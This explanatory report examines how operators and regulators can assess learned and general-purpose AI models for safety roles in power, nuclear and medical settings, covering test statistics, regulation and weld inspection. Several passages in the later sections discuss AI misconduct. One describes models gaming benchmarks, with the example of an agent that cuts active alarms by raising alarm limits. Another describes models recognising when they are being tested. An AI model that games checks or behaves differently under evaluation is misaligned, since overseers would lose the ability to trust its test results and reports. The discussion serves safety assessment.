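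Impact assessment remains useful for everything around the model. If retraining changes the weights but not the size of the network, the limit on its running time still applies. Engineers have to repeat any proofs about the network, but a verifier can do most of this automatically. An independent monitor needs little new work if its proof doesn't depend on assumptions about the model.

### Change plans approved in advance

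Regulators also have to decide whether to review each new version. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the original device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes its planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. After approval, it can release changes that follow the plan without applying again.

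For example, a plan for a model that reads scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners. It could require each version to find at least 90% of tumours in a fresh test set, with the detection rate for any patient group falling no more than two percentage points from before. Setting these limits in advance stops a manufacturer from choosing a more convenient test after seeing the results, but it does not reduce the amount of testing needed to demonstrate a given failure rate.

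If a plan compares each version only with the previous one and allows a loss of half a percentage point, ten updates could lower performance by five points without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore also compare each version with the original. Repeated attempts are another risk, because a manufacturer that tries 20 inadequate versions has up to a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at 95% confidence.

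A similar plan could suit a power company that expects to replace sensors or add wind farms. It would be less useful in an event like the lockdowns, because nobody can approve a detailed response to an unforeseen change. For such events, the company can at least specify in the plan when staff must stop using the model and what they should use instead.

### How late monitoring notices

Monitoring a system in service can show that the old evidence no longer applies, and over time it can provide new evidence. How quickly it does either depends mostly on how soon the right answer is known. An electricity company can compare each forecast with actual demand almost immediately, so EDF's staff could see within days that something was wrong. In an even faster example from the National Academies, a driverless car's computer can check its prediction of a pedestrian's path within seconds.

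In medicine, a rise in a model's error rate may take months to detect. In a hypothetical hospital, 30 patients a month have a tumour that a model should find on a scan. The model normally misses 5% of these tumours, but a software update on the scanner raises this to 10%. Doctors discover the missed tumours about six months later, when the patients return with symptoms.

In six months the hospital would expect nine misses at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 15 misses, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the change from six months of cases and about a 4% chance of a false alarm. But it has to wait another six months for the last of those results. By then the model will have missed about 36 tumours over the year, 18 more than at the old rate.

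Extra checks would not quickly show whether the model misses more tumours after the scanner update. If the hospital takes 6,000 scans a month and a radiologist rereads a random 5% of them, those 300 scans will include only one or two patients with a tumour. At the new miss rate, the radiologist would find a missed tumour about once every seven months. Comparing images from before and after the update is much faster because it doesn't require knowing which patients have tumours, but it can show only that the images have changed. If they have, the hospital could have radiologists read all the scans until it has tested the model on images from the updated scanner.

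A model can also affect the data used to evaluate it. The 2026 sepsis study counted patients as having sepsis partly based on whether doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics. An alert might have prompted those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, which suggests that this effect was small, but they acknowledge that it may have inflated the model's measured accuracy.

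Adelard warns that people who have seen a model work well may keep trusting it after conditions change, so without formal monitoring, staff may be slow to notice a decline in its performance. Real demands for a reactor trip are so rare that even formal monitoring of them gives almost no warning. The operator therefore has to look for changes in the sensors and the plant, and repeat the simulated tests when it finds any.

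## Which standard the evidence has to meet

People can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to use a model, because they hold it to different standards. A model that fails once in 500 demands meets a target of no more than one failure in 100. It is less reliable than a conventional program that fails once in 10,000, but more reliable than a person who fails once in 50. Adelard concluded against learned components by comparing them with conventional software. Aviation regulators set an absolute rate for catastrophic failures, and Waymo's safety record is usually compared with that of human drivers. British law permits a wider comparison, in which an operator weighs the total risk with the model against the total risk without it.

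### As low as reasonably practicable

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer must therefore take a precaution even when the burden seems slightly greater than the benefit.

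*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests treating a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The figures apply to the total risk a person faces, so an engineer cannot read a model's permitted failure rate from them.

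When ONR assesses whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), it lets the operator consider all the relevant risks over the plant's lifetime, including related risks at connected plants. A model that is less reliable than conventional software can therefore still be justified if it lowers the total risk and the remaining risk is tolerable. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts, gives the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves that workers use to handle some radioactive materials. If an AI system did this work, the risk that it would damage the cabinet might be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose.

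### A glove box in invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, except the legal dose limit. Twenty workers handle material by hand, and each receives 5 millisieverts of radiation a year, a quarter of the British limit for a worker. About once in ten years, one of them tears a glove, and the leak exposes two people to 10 millisieverts each.

A robot guided by a learned camera model could take over most of the work. It would make 10,000 movements a year and get 1 in 500 wrong, which is 20 errors a year. A worker would have to correct each error by hand and would receive 0.5 millisieverts each time. A conventional device that limits the robot's force would prevent most damage, but 1 error in 100 would still cause a leak as bad as one from a torn glove. The table gives the workers' combined dose in millisieverts a year.

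| Source of the dose | By hand | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 100 | 20 |
| Correcting the robot's errors | 0 | 10 |
| Leaks | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 102 | 34 |

The robot causes twice as many leaks as the workers did, but the total dose falls by two-thirds. A worker caught in a leak would receive about 12 millisieverts that year, which is still below the limit of 20.

The comparison also makes the model much easier to test. Each error adds 0.7 millisieverts on average, counting both the correction and the chance of a leak. The robot would have to make about 117 errors a year, or one in every 85 movements, to cancel the benefit. About 255 independent movements without an error would exclude a rate that high with 95% confidence. At one movement a minute, that test would take just over four hours, while excluding an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 movements, or 500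 hours.

But ALARP requires more than an improvement on current practice. If the workers could use a mechanical arm with no learned component from behind a shield, the total dose might be only 25 millisieverts. The operator would then have to choose the arm unless its extra cost was grossly disproportionate to the further reduction. The three nuclear regulators similarly recommend the simplest suitable technology, because engineers can analyse more of the ways it might fail.

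### Benefits that nobody has measured

Glove-box workers wear dosimeters, so after a year the operator can check whether their exposure fell. Other benefits are harder to check. ONR mentions faster clean-up of old nuclear sites as a possible benefit of AI. If a waste silo has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, emptying it five years early avoids about a 0.5% chance of a leak. An operator could use this to justify a large number of sorting errors. But if the project falls five years behind for some other reason, the errors remain without the benefit. ONR also notes that AI has had only limited operational use at nuclear sites, so operators have little experience to check their predictions against.

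The people who benefit may also differ from the people at risk. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy responding to the British energy regulator Ofgem, treats a wider benefit that comes with harm to individuals as the difficult case. In the glove-box example, the same workers receive the lower dose and bear the risk of leaks. If a leak could reach a nearby town, its residents would bear a new risk without any of the benefit. The total dose would not show this difference, which is one reason to check the risks to workers and the public separately.

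### Failures missing from the comparison

A failure that nobody has thought of counts as zero risk in the calculation. In the glove-box example, the robot might overheat and start a fire that exposes 300 people to 20 millisieverts each. One such fire every 50 years would add an average of 120 millisieverts a year, making the robot more dangerous than working by hand. Even one every 88 years would cancel the benefit. Service records alone would need more than 260 years without a fire to exclude that rate, so the operator would have to rely on the robot's design. An afternoon of testing could show that the robot handles material well enough, but not that the comparison accounts for every failure.

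The three nuclear regulators describe a less obvious case. A model analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can cause the reactor to trip. The model has no direct connection to the reactor, but it places extra demands on the protection system. An operator who compared only maintenance costs and turbine repairs would miss this effect.

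The regulators also warn that one cause could make AI systems fail at several reactors. For example, ten power stations that use the same model for inspections may all miss the same kind of defect, whereas ten human inspectors would each have different weaknesses.

ONR accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a time, provided the operator can show that the risk remains tolerable and ALARP. It suggests extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the system better. For the robot, the operator might limit the amount of material in the glove box at first, which would reduce the harm from an unexpected failure even though nobody could estimate how likely that failure was.

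### How often people make mistakes

A claim that a model is better than the staff requires an error rate for the staff. The three nuclear regulators consider human capabilities and vulnerabilities well established after decades of experience, which may be true in general but does not give the error rate for a particular task at a particular site. If a radiographer misses four defects in a test with 50 defective welds, the estimated miss rate is 8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%. A model known to miss 5% could be better or worse than this radiographer. People may also be more careful in a test than at the end of a night shift, so the test could understate their usual error rate and make the model look worse by comparison.

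A record with no errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. ONR reported that the manual waste-sorting process put no items in the wrong category. If that record covered 3,000 independent items, it would rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1 in 2,000. An operator can reduce these problems by giving the staff and the model the same items under normal working conditions and having someone else establish the correct answers. The trial would still need to be long if defects are rare.

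### What authorities ask for

The three nuclear regulators set no failure rate, and they state that their principles are neither requirements nor guidance. They classify uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. When a failure would be serious but people have time to check the output, as with a tool that helps design a safety system, the regulators call for a robust check. When there is no time to check, as with some control and protection algorithms, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failures. This approach is closest to setting a required outcome, because operators must show that they control the risk but can choose how. Approval by one regulator does not commit the other two.

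Some say that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, which would make a numerical limit hard to enforce. That claim is too sweeping for a neural network that screens a power grid, since the operator can check its answers, but it is much more convincing for one that triggers a reactor trip.

The EU's AI Act is binding and mostly sets out a process for developers to follow. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The main duties are risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment and registration (Mondaq, 2026). Article 9 also requires an outcome, which is that the developer judges the remaining risk to be acceptable, and it requires tests against thresholds set in advance.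 Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Neither article gives a figure, so one developer could set a threshold of 99% and another 99.9% for the same task, and each would have to defend its choice.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and pressure equipment. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the change had entered into force. According to Mondaq, the delay happened because the technical standards and guidance companies needed were not ready. Those standards could define "appropriate" more precisely, but until they exist, developers have to interpret the word themselves.

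In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a profile, or version, of its general AI risk framework for operators of critical infrastructure. In a two-page concept note from April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce that the profile will guide operators towards particular risk-management practices. It will therefore mainly describe a process, and the note contains no failure rates. The note lists properties that critical infrastructure needs, including deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation. Deterministic behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because a fixed network can be deterministic and still miss every slow leak. Fail-safe operation is more useful, since it concerns what happens to the plant when the model is wrong.

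The profile will be voluntary, but Mondaq expects it to become the baseline for energy companies in practice, because insurers and business partners write NIST's advice into contracts and litigants cite it in court as evidence of reasonable care. American pipeline-security rules already let operators use NIST's cybersecurity framework to show compliance. NIST is also revising the general AI framework, so operators cannot yet know exactly what either document will contain.

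Ofgem puts the most emphasis on outcomes. In *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input published in June, Ofgem asked how energy companies could show that their AI systems deliver "safe, fair and effective outcomes". The call introduced no new requirements. Ofgem also asked what level of rigour would suit safety-critical uses, and noted that the industry lacks a shared understanding of how much evidence is enough. In *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, it asked for feedback on a proposal to introduce good-practice guidance on the subject.

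An outcome standard is practical for billing errors, which a company can count every month, but much less so for blackouts. If a model doubled the rate of major blackouts from one in 20 years to one in ten, there would still be about a 37% chance of none in the first decade. Operators would need to count more frequent warning signs, such as overloaded lines, and show that these predict blackouts.

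### Uses that could pass

None of these documents sets a required failure rate, so operators still have to propose a standard and defend it. If the standard is an absolute failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a network that screens grid operating points could realistically meet it. A learned reactor trip function could meet it only if the regulator trusted the simulated accidents used to test it. No learned component could be shown by test results alone to meet aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour.

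Far fewer models could match conventional software. A small decision tree that engineers can read rule by rule could, and a small network might if it had a precise specification and proofs that cover its operating range. A camera model that looks for people on a railway could not, because nobody can write its specification. This standard would exclude the camera model even if it made the railway safer.

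The comparison of total risk allows the most uses. The glove-box robot could pass if a simpler machine could not do the job at reasonable cost. A model that checks weld X-rays after a radiographer has read every film and recorded a decision could also pass, since it could add detections without making the first reading less careful. However, the comparison is strict where current methods are already good. A learned reactor trip would probably increase the risk, because it would replace a conventional system that may already have a justified failure probability of 1 in 10,000. A weld-inspection model that replaced the radiographer to save money would have to be at least as good as the radiographer, whose miss rate the operator may not know.

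## Whether general-purpose models can be assessed for a safety role

The models in the earlier sections each had one job, such as finding a runway or forecasting demand, but a large language model can attempt almost any task that someone can describe in writing. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can also build an agent on it, which is a program that lets the model take actions, such as running software or changing settings, and feeds back the results so that it can choose the next action. A grid company could ask the same agent to summarise the overnight alarms and then to draft a plan for taking a power line out of service.

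### What changes for the assessor

Statistical testing needs an operational profile, and nobody can draw one up for questions that staff type in their own words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. An operator could collect a year of real questions and test the model on those, but staff will ask different questions in an emergency.

Some relevant information also never reaches the model. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. Experienced operators used to anticipate problems from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around, but they missed these signs once they sat in front of screens. A language model that reads only the plant's data lacks these signs too, and its training text contains little of what those operators knew.

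The same prompt can produce different answers. Engineers usually build in this randomness on purpose, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. The formula for failure-free tests still works for the average failure rate, but the assessor cannot clear an individual input with one test. A model that handles a particular alarm correctly 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing ten tests on it in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 on that alarm takes 300 runs without a failure, so a regression set of past failures requires far more testing.

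The task can also change, because staff can give the model new work by editing a sentence in its instructions. Those instructions are therefore part of the component, along with the model's settings and any software it can use. Shaw warns that successful products tend to accumulate responsibilities. A tool that the operator assessed for summarising alarms might be recommending responses to them a year later, although nobody has tested it for that.

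Finally, many operators would rent the model from a supplier who can replace it. Shaw describes a similar problem with conventional software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed configuration file, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had validated the program in February and regarded the new file as only data. Even an improvement can cause errors. Shaw mentions software whose users had compensated for a bug, so fixing it made their results wrong. An operator can avoid unexpected updates by running a stored copy of a model on its own computers, if the supplier allows it.

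### What an 80% success rate is worth

Language models now score very highly on difficult tests. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has developed a measure that makes their capabilities easier to compare. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is several times shorter.

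Even an 80% success rate is very low for a safety function. It means one failure in five attempts, twice as many as the weakest safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows. This failure rate is close to the failure probability of 0.3 that ONR lets an operator claim for a computer system without a robust justification.

METR fits a curve in which the success rate on tasks of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

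where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve gives a rough idea of what higher success rates would imply. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, which makes b about 0.86.

| Success rate | Failures | Weakest rate allowed for | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | – | 11.3 hours |
| 80% | 1 in 5 | – | 2.3 hours |
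| 90% | 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 3.3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 13 seconds |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 0.9 seconds |

The lower rows extend the curve far beyond anything METR has measured, so they are an illustration, not a forecast. A few hundred tasks cannot show whether a model fails once in 1,000 attempts at easy tasks. The curve also averages over different tasks. A model with an 80% success rate on two-hour tasks might almost always succeed at one and almost always fail at another, so an operator has to test the model on the specific task it wants done.

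The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. If that continued and the curve kept its shape, the 99.9% horizon would grow from 13 seconds to an hour in just under three years. To demonstrate that reliability, the operator would still need about 3,000 independent hour-long tasks without a failure. The supplier would probably have released several new models before the testing was over.

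The 11.3 hours in the table is uncertain. It is the lowest of three estimates that METR gave in June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The others were 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ in how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test to get credit without doing the task as intended. Treating those runs as failures gives 11.3 hours, and treating them as successes gives more than 270. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had already called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

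A safety assessor should count any run in which the agent cheats as a failure. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of active alarms could do so by raising the alarm limits, and it would get full marks on a test that counted only the remaining alarms.

### Tests that the model can recognise

A test result supports a reliability claim only if the model behaves in service as it did in the test. A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy problem, without any intention to deceive. If training rewarded careful answers mostly on inputs that looked like tests, the model may answer other inputs less carefully.

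If a model can recognise tests, its results may support a much weaker safety claim. Suppose it passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and 300 passes are enough to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100, but not 1 in 1,000. The assessor doesn't know which tests went unrecognised, or that there were so few.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. Identifying a test when asked does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, but it removes the usual reason for assuming that it behaves the same, which is that it can't tell the difference. The models studied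 are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at this.

Shadow mode helps because the model receives inputs from the real plant, which look exactly as they would in service. It works best for a model that only gives advice. An agent's actions would change what happens next, but in shadow mode they aren't carried out, so the agent never sees their results. Simulations can supply those results but may be recognisable as tests. This problem is worst for reactor accidents and other rare emergencies, where operators most need the evidence and nearly all the tests have to be simulated.

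### Benchmark scores that move

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, an American think tank, argues that language models have become more capable without becoming dependable enough for safety-critical use. Carchidi wants a model in such a role to answer accurately and to give the same answer each time to the same input. He finds neither accuracy nor consistency in language models, and sees no sign that current research is heading towards them.

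His main example is Blocksworld, a test in which a model has to plan how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only 52.8% and 37.3% on two altered versions. It solved 23.6% of standard problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them at much lower cost.

A model's score can also depend on how the test is run. In one experiment, researchers changed the single character that separated the sample questions in a prompt. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy dropped by 40% when a question mark replaced an exclamation mark, and GPT-4o's best and worst scores on another test differed by 45.6%. In another study, some small models' mathematics scores varied by up to 8% depending on which group of processors ran the models.

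Most of these models are old, and some of the examples are more outdated than others. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Performance still fell when they disguised the names in the problems, but less than in earlier models. Carchidi's evidence of weak mathematical proofs, from the spring of 2025, is even more outdated. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, up from about 5% for the best model in July 2025.

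A model's score can depend on the software around it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two results for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems. If an operator connected the model to different software, neither score would describe the resulting system.

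Carchidi underrates the progress, since newer models fail less often on the tasks he chose. His narrower claim is that a high score does not guarantee success on the next problem, and none of the newer results contradicts it. He also cites the National Academies' view that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap between 95% and 99.99999999%.

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Carchidi describes an experiment that casts doubt on whether this provides the traceability that neural networks lack. Researchers trained three small models to find routes through a grid, using the written steps of a conventional algorithm as examples. The model that did best had learned from steps that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. These were small models built for the experiment, but the result shows that a model can reach the right answer after steps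 that do not support it. An inspector therefore can't accept the written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### The advice from cybersecurity agencies

CISA and its partner agencies, from seven countries in total, have issued voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, where "safety" means physical safety, not data security. The sentence appears in a table of risks, where the agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough for independent critical decisions and that a language model can fabricate plausible information. They give no measured failure rates.

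They still expect operators to use language models, but mostly in business systems, on data copied out of the control network. They advise sending this data out without giving the AI system a permanent connection back into that network. Near the equipment, they expect operators to use smaller predictive models, for example to spot a failing generator. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

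The last recommendation depends on people having enough time to intervene, as the experiments on automation bias and takeover times suggest. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. One event can also require many interventions at once. Carchidi describes how a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic signals were dead. The company's remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed by the sudden number of cases. Those cars are not language models, but a control room supervising dozens of agents would face the same shortage of staff.

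### Checking the plan instead of the model

Many researchers accept that nobody can verify a large language model and propose verifying its output instead. This approach is often called neuro-symbolic because it combines a neural network with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules that people can read.

When the grid company plans to remove a line from service, the model writes a list of switching steps. A conventional program then simulates them one by one and rejects the plan if it would open an isolator that is still carrying current, earth a live line or overload another line. Like the train's monitor, the checking program can go through the conventional assessment route, and it doesn't matter if the model would have written a different plan a minute later.

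The checker catches only plans that break its rules. If an engineer asks for a plan to de-energize line 7 and the model writes a correct plan for line 1, the plan passes and line 7 stays live. If the model makes this mistake once in 500 requests, the checker does not reduce that rate. The company needs another safeguard, such as comparing the plan with the work permit and having the crew test the line before they touch it.

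*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* extends the idea to whole systems with contracts between components. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it promises about its outputs. If component 1 passes its output to component 2, engineers have to show that

what component 1 promises implies what component 2 assumes.

For a model that recognises pedestrians, the output would include a location, a time, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions in which the answer is valid. The model would also have to be able to report "unknown". The paper acknowledges that stating a guarantee does not ensure that the model meets it. A separate program can check each output if correctness has a formal definition. For tasks without one, such as recognising a pedestrian, engineers still depend on tests and on a fallback such as the Simplex arrangement.

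In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a working system of this kind, which their company, MSBAI, built for engineering and operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine can veto them, and the final decision comes from a validated physical calculation. In one test, the system set up airflow simulations for 100 aircraft shapes that were new to it, with one attempt at each. The share that converged on a stable result rose from under 1% to 74%. In another test, adding retrieved knowledge and specialised training raised its success rate at operating a visualisation program from 55% to 75%.

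The company reported these figures itself. A 26% failure rate would be far too high for a reactor trip, but it can be acceptable for a simulation because the software reports the failure and the engineer can try again. If attempts were independent, 98% of cases would converge within three tries, but a shape that fails once may well fail every time. A converged simulation can also be wrong. The company's plans for controlling a small reactor are still largely research goals, so the results provide little evidence yet about plant operation.

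Carchidi objects that isolating a model until its errors no longer matter also removes most of its value. This is true of some designs, but not of the switching plan, which an engineer might take an hour to write and the checker can verify in seconds. He favours neuro-symbolic systems and wants the US government to spend about $1.5 billion on them over five years, starting with $200 million. The money might produce better methods, but a neuro-symbolic system's guarantees cover only the part that follows explicit rules.

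Grosvenor and colleagues agree with the cybersecurity agencies that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions, but they conclude that learned models could be allowed closer to the equipment than the agencies recommend, provided that a verified program can block any action.

Operators can also use a language model to write control software before it is installed in the plant. The finished program then does not change, so engineers can review it, test it and sometimes prove it correct, as they would any other program. Assessors therefore have plenty to examine under ONR's independent leg, but the production leg is weaker. Shaw cites concerns that AI tools are used as if the code contained enough information, when the reasons for a design and the risks its engineers considered are usually recorded elsewhere or not at all. A reviewer who finds an odd time delay in a program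 written by a model may have nobody to ask why it is there.

### How quickly operators are adopting AI

In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. A safety case that relies on a human fallback would then weaken every year, even if the model never changed.

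A survey suggests that industrial companies are widely interested in AI but that few use agents yet. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for industrial cybersecurity. Only 5.0% had agents in production, and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. 11.9% had formally worked out which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Two security companies that sell to this market sponsored the survey. It covers cybersecurity rather than plant control, so it can't show how many operators use language models in control rooms.

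FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* reports that the US Department of Energy uses a language-processing tool to gather information about incidents around its sites, including nuclear weapons facilities. The department's public inventory of AI uses gave no details of how the department manages the tool's risks. The tool does not control equipment, but a missed or false report could delay an emergency response.

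Poor record-keeping is a more basic problem. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. It may not be possible to establish why a language model acted as it did, but ordinary logging can capture the rest. CISA recommends recording inputs and outputs, and giving the AI system its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff. Without a record of the exact prompt, the model version and the actions taken, an operator can't count failures, repeat a failed case or tell whether a new version has fixed it.

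## How to state what a capability study has shown

Even a careful test is of little use in a safety case if the operator reports only a score. Weld inspection, which nuclear companies discussed with ONR in its 2026 trial, shows how much the wording matters. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, want a model to read X-ray films of welds before a person does. The model would look for pores, wormholes (long, narrow cavities) and places where the metal has not fused. A missed defect could later let radioactive material leak.

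In the design ONR describes, one learned component separates films with defects from clear ones, and a second decides whether each defect is acceptable. A radiographer then reviews every film with an unacceptable defect but only periodically checks the cleared films. ONR's report roughly estimates the benefit to a typical new-build project at £20 million. The test results in the rest of this example are invented.

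### From accuracy to missed defects

Suppose the companies report that the model is 99% accurate on 10,000 films, one for each weld. If 2% of the welds have an unacceptable defect, 200 of the films show one. A program that simply cleared every film would be 98% accurate. A model with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors. It misses half of the defective welds if those errors are all missed defects, and none if they are all false alarms.

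The companies should therefore report missed defects separately. ASTM (2021), the standards body, treats a false alarm as less critical than a miss, which would put a faulty part into service. But the companies should report false alarms too. NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) points out that an inspector who calls everything a flaw will find 100% of the flaws. In the weld project, the companies trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the test cannot show how many sound welds a model would flag. With 9,800 films of sound welds, each percentage point of false alarms gives the radiographer 98 more films to read.

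The claim also has to cover the whole task. If the first component finds 99% of the unacceptable defects and the second classifies 99% of those correctly, only about 98% reach the radiographer. A company that reported only the first figure would understate the share of defects missed by about half.

The statement then gives the conditions of the study: the metal, the wall thickness, the X-ray procedure, and the types and sizes of defect. A gap where the metal has not fused can be very thin, and it shows up clearly only if the X-ray beam runs along it. Neither the model nor the radiographer can find a defect that left no trace on the film, so a claim about defects visible on the film is not a claim about all defects in the weld.

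Which claim the companies can make depends on where the labels came from. If radiographers labelled the films and found only 90% of the real defects, a model that missed 1% of the labelled defects could miss up to 10.9% of the real ones. The 90% figure is plausible, since the magazine Operations Engineer, in an account of ONR's earlier trial, gives about the same figure for human inspectors looking for defects in plant structures. Cutting open the rejected welds would confirm the defects that the radiographers found. To find the ones they missed, the companies would also have to cut open some accepted welds, or make welds with deliberate defects.

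### What 300 films can support

If the model flags all 300 films in a test, and the films come from 300 different defective welds that played no part in training, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This follows from the formula for failure-free tests. With 2% of welds defective, the model would wrongly clear at most

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

of all welds, or 2 in 10,000, before anyone samples the cleared films. The 2% is an estimate as well. If a new welding machine doubled the defect rate, the number of wrongly cleared welds would double without any change in the model.

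The bound is much weaker if the films are related. Suppose the 300 films are five views of each of 60 welds. Statisticians often approximate the number of independent cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of films, m is the number of films per weld, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same weld. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 films are worth 100. If the model always catches either all five views or none, ρ is 1 and they are worth only 60. Since the model missed nothing, the test gives no information about ρ, and a cautious assessor would assume 1.

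Defective films are also scarce. At a defect rate of 2%, a company has to X-ray about 15,000 welds to collect 300 defective ones. Developers therefore often make synthetic films, for example by pasting an image of a real pore into a film of a sound weld. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* calls such methods the key technology behind recent progress, because they produce enough training data from a limited number of flaws.

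Synthetic films are weaker evidence in the final test. If 270 of the 300 films are synthetic, only 30 give direct evidence about real defects. The model might also have learned to detect the edges of the pasted patch. Testers can check for this by pasting in patches of sound weld, which the model should not flag. The table shows what the same perfect score supports in each case.

| The 300 films | Independent real cases | Limit on the miss rate | Wrongly cleared per 10,000 welds |
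|---|---|---|---|
| 300 different welds | 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| Five views of each of 60 welds | 60 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 30 real films and 270 synthetic ones | 30 | 9.5% | 19 |

The claims in the last two rows are cautious. Engineers could claim more if they showed that different views of a weld are independent, or that the model responds to synthetic defects as it does to real ones.

### Ninety per cent detection with 95% confidence

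Engineers in non-destructive testing, who inspect parts without damaging them, have dealt with similar problems for decades, and they tie each claim to a flaw size. An aircraft-engineering handbook on the AFGROW website defines the probability of detection as the proportion of all cracks of a given size that representative inspectors will find in a defined population of parts and a defined environment.

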